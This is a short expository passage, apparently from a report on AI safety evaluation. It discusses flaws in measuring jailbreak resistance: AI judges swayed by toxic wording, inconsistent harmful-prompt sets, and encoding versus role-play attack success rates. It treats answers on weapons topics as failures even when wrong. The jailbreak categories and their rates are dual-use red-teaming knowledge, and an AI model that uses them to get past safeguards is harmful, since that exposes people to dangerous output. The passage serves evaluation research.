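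In *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) also found that AI judges tend to rely on toxic language. These judges could therefore rate calm, accurate instructions as safer than angry, useless ones. The same paper found that a model's jailbreak success rate does not match how much dangerous knowledge it has. The requests used in tests also vary in how harmful they are. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes a published category of ten "harmful" prompts, only one of which clearly broke OpenAI's rules.

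A low rate of unsafe responses to disguised prompts may not mean that the model refused them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* gives this warning about encoding tricks, which got unsafe responses less than 15% of the time, compared with 35.7% for role play and templates. If a model merely failed to decode a prompt, its successor may be able to decode it.

For some subjects, a developer should count an answer as a failure even if it is wrong. Wu and colleagues cite instructions for chemical and biological weapons as an example, and acknowledge that their method would understate the risk there. A wrong answer still shows that the safety training did not stop the model from answering, and the attacker can use the same attack on a model that knows more.
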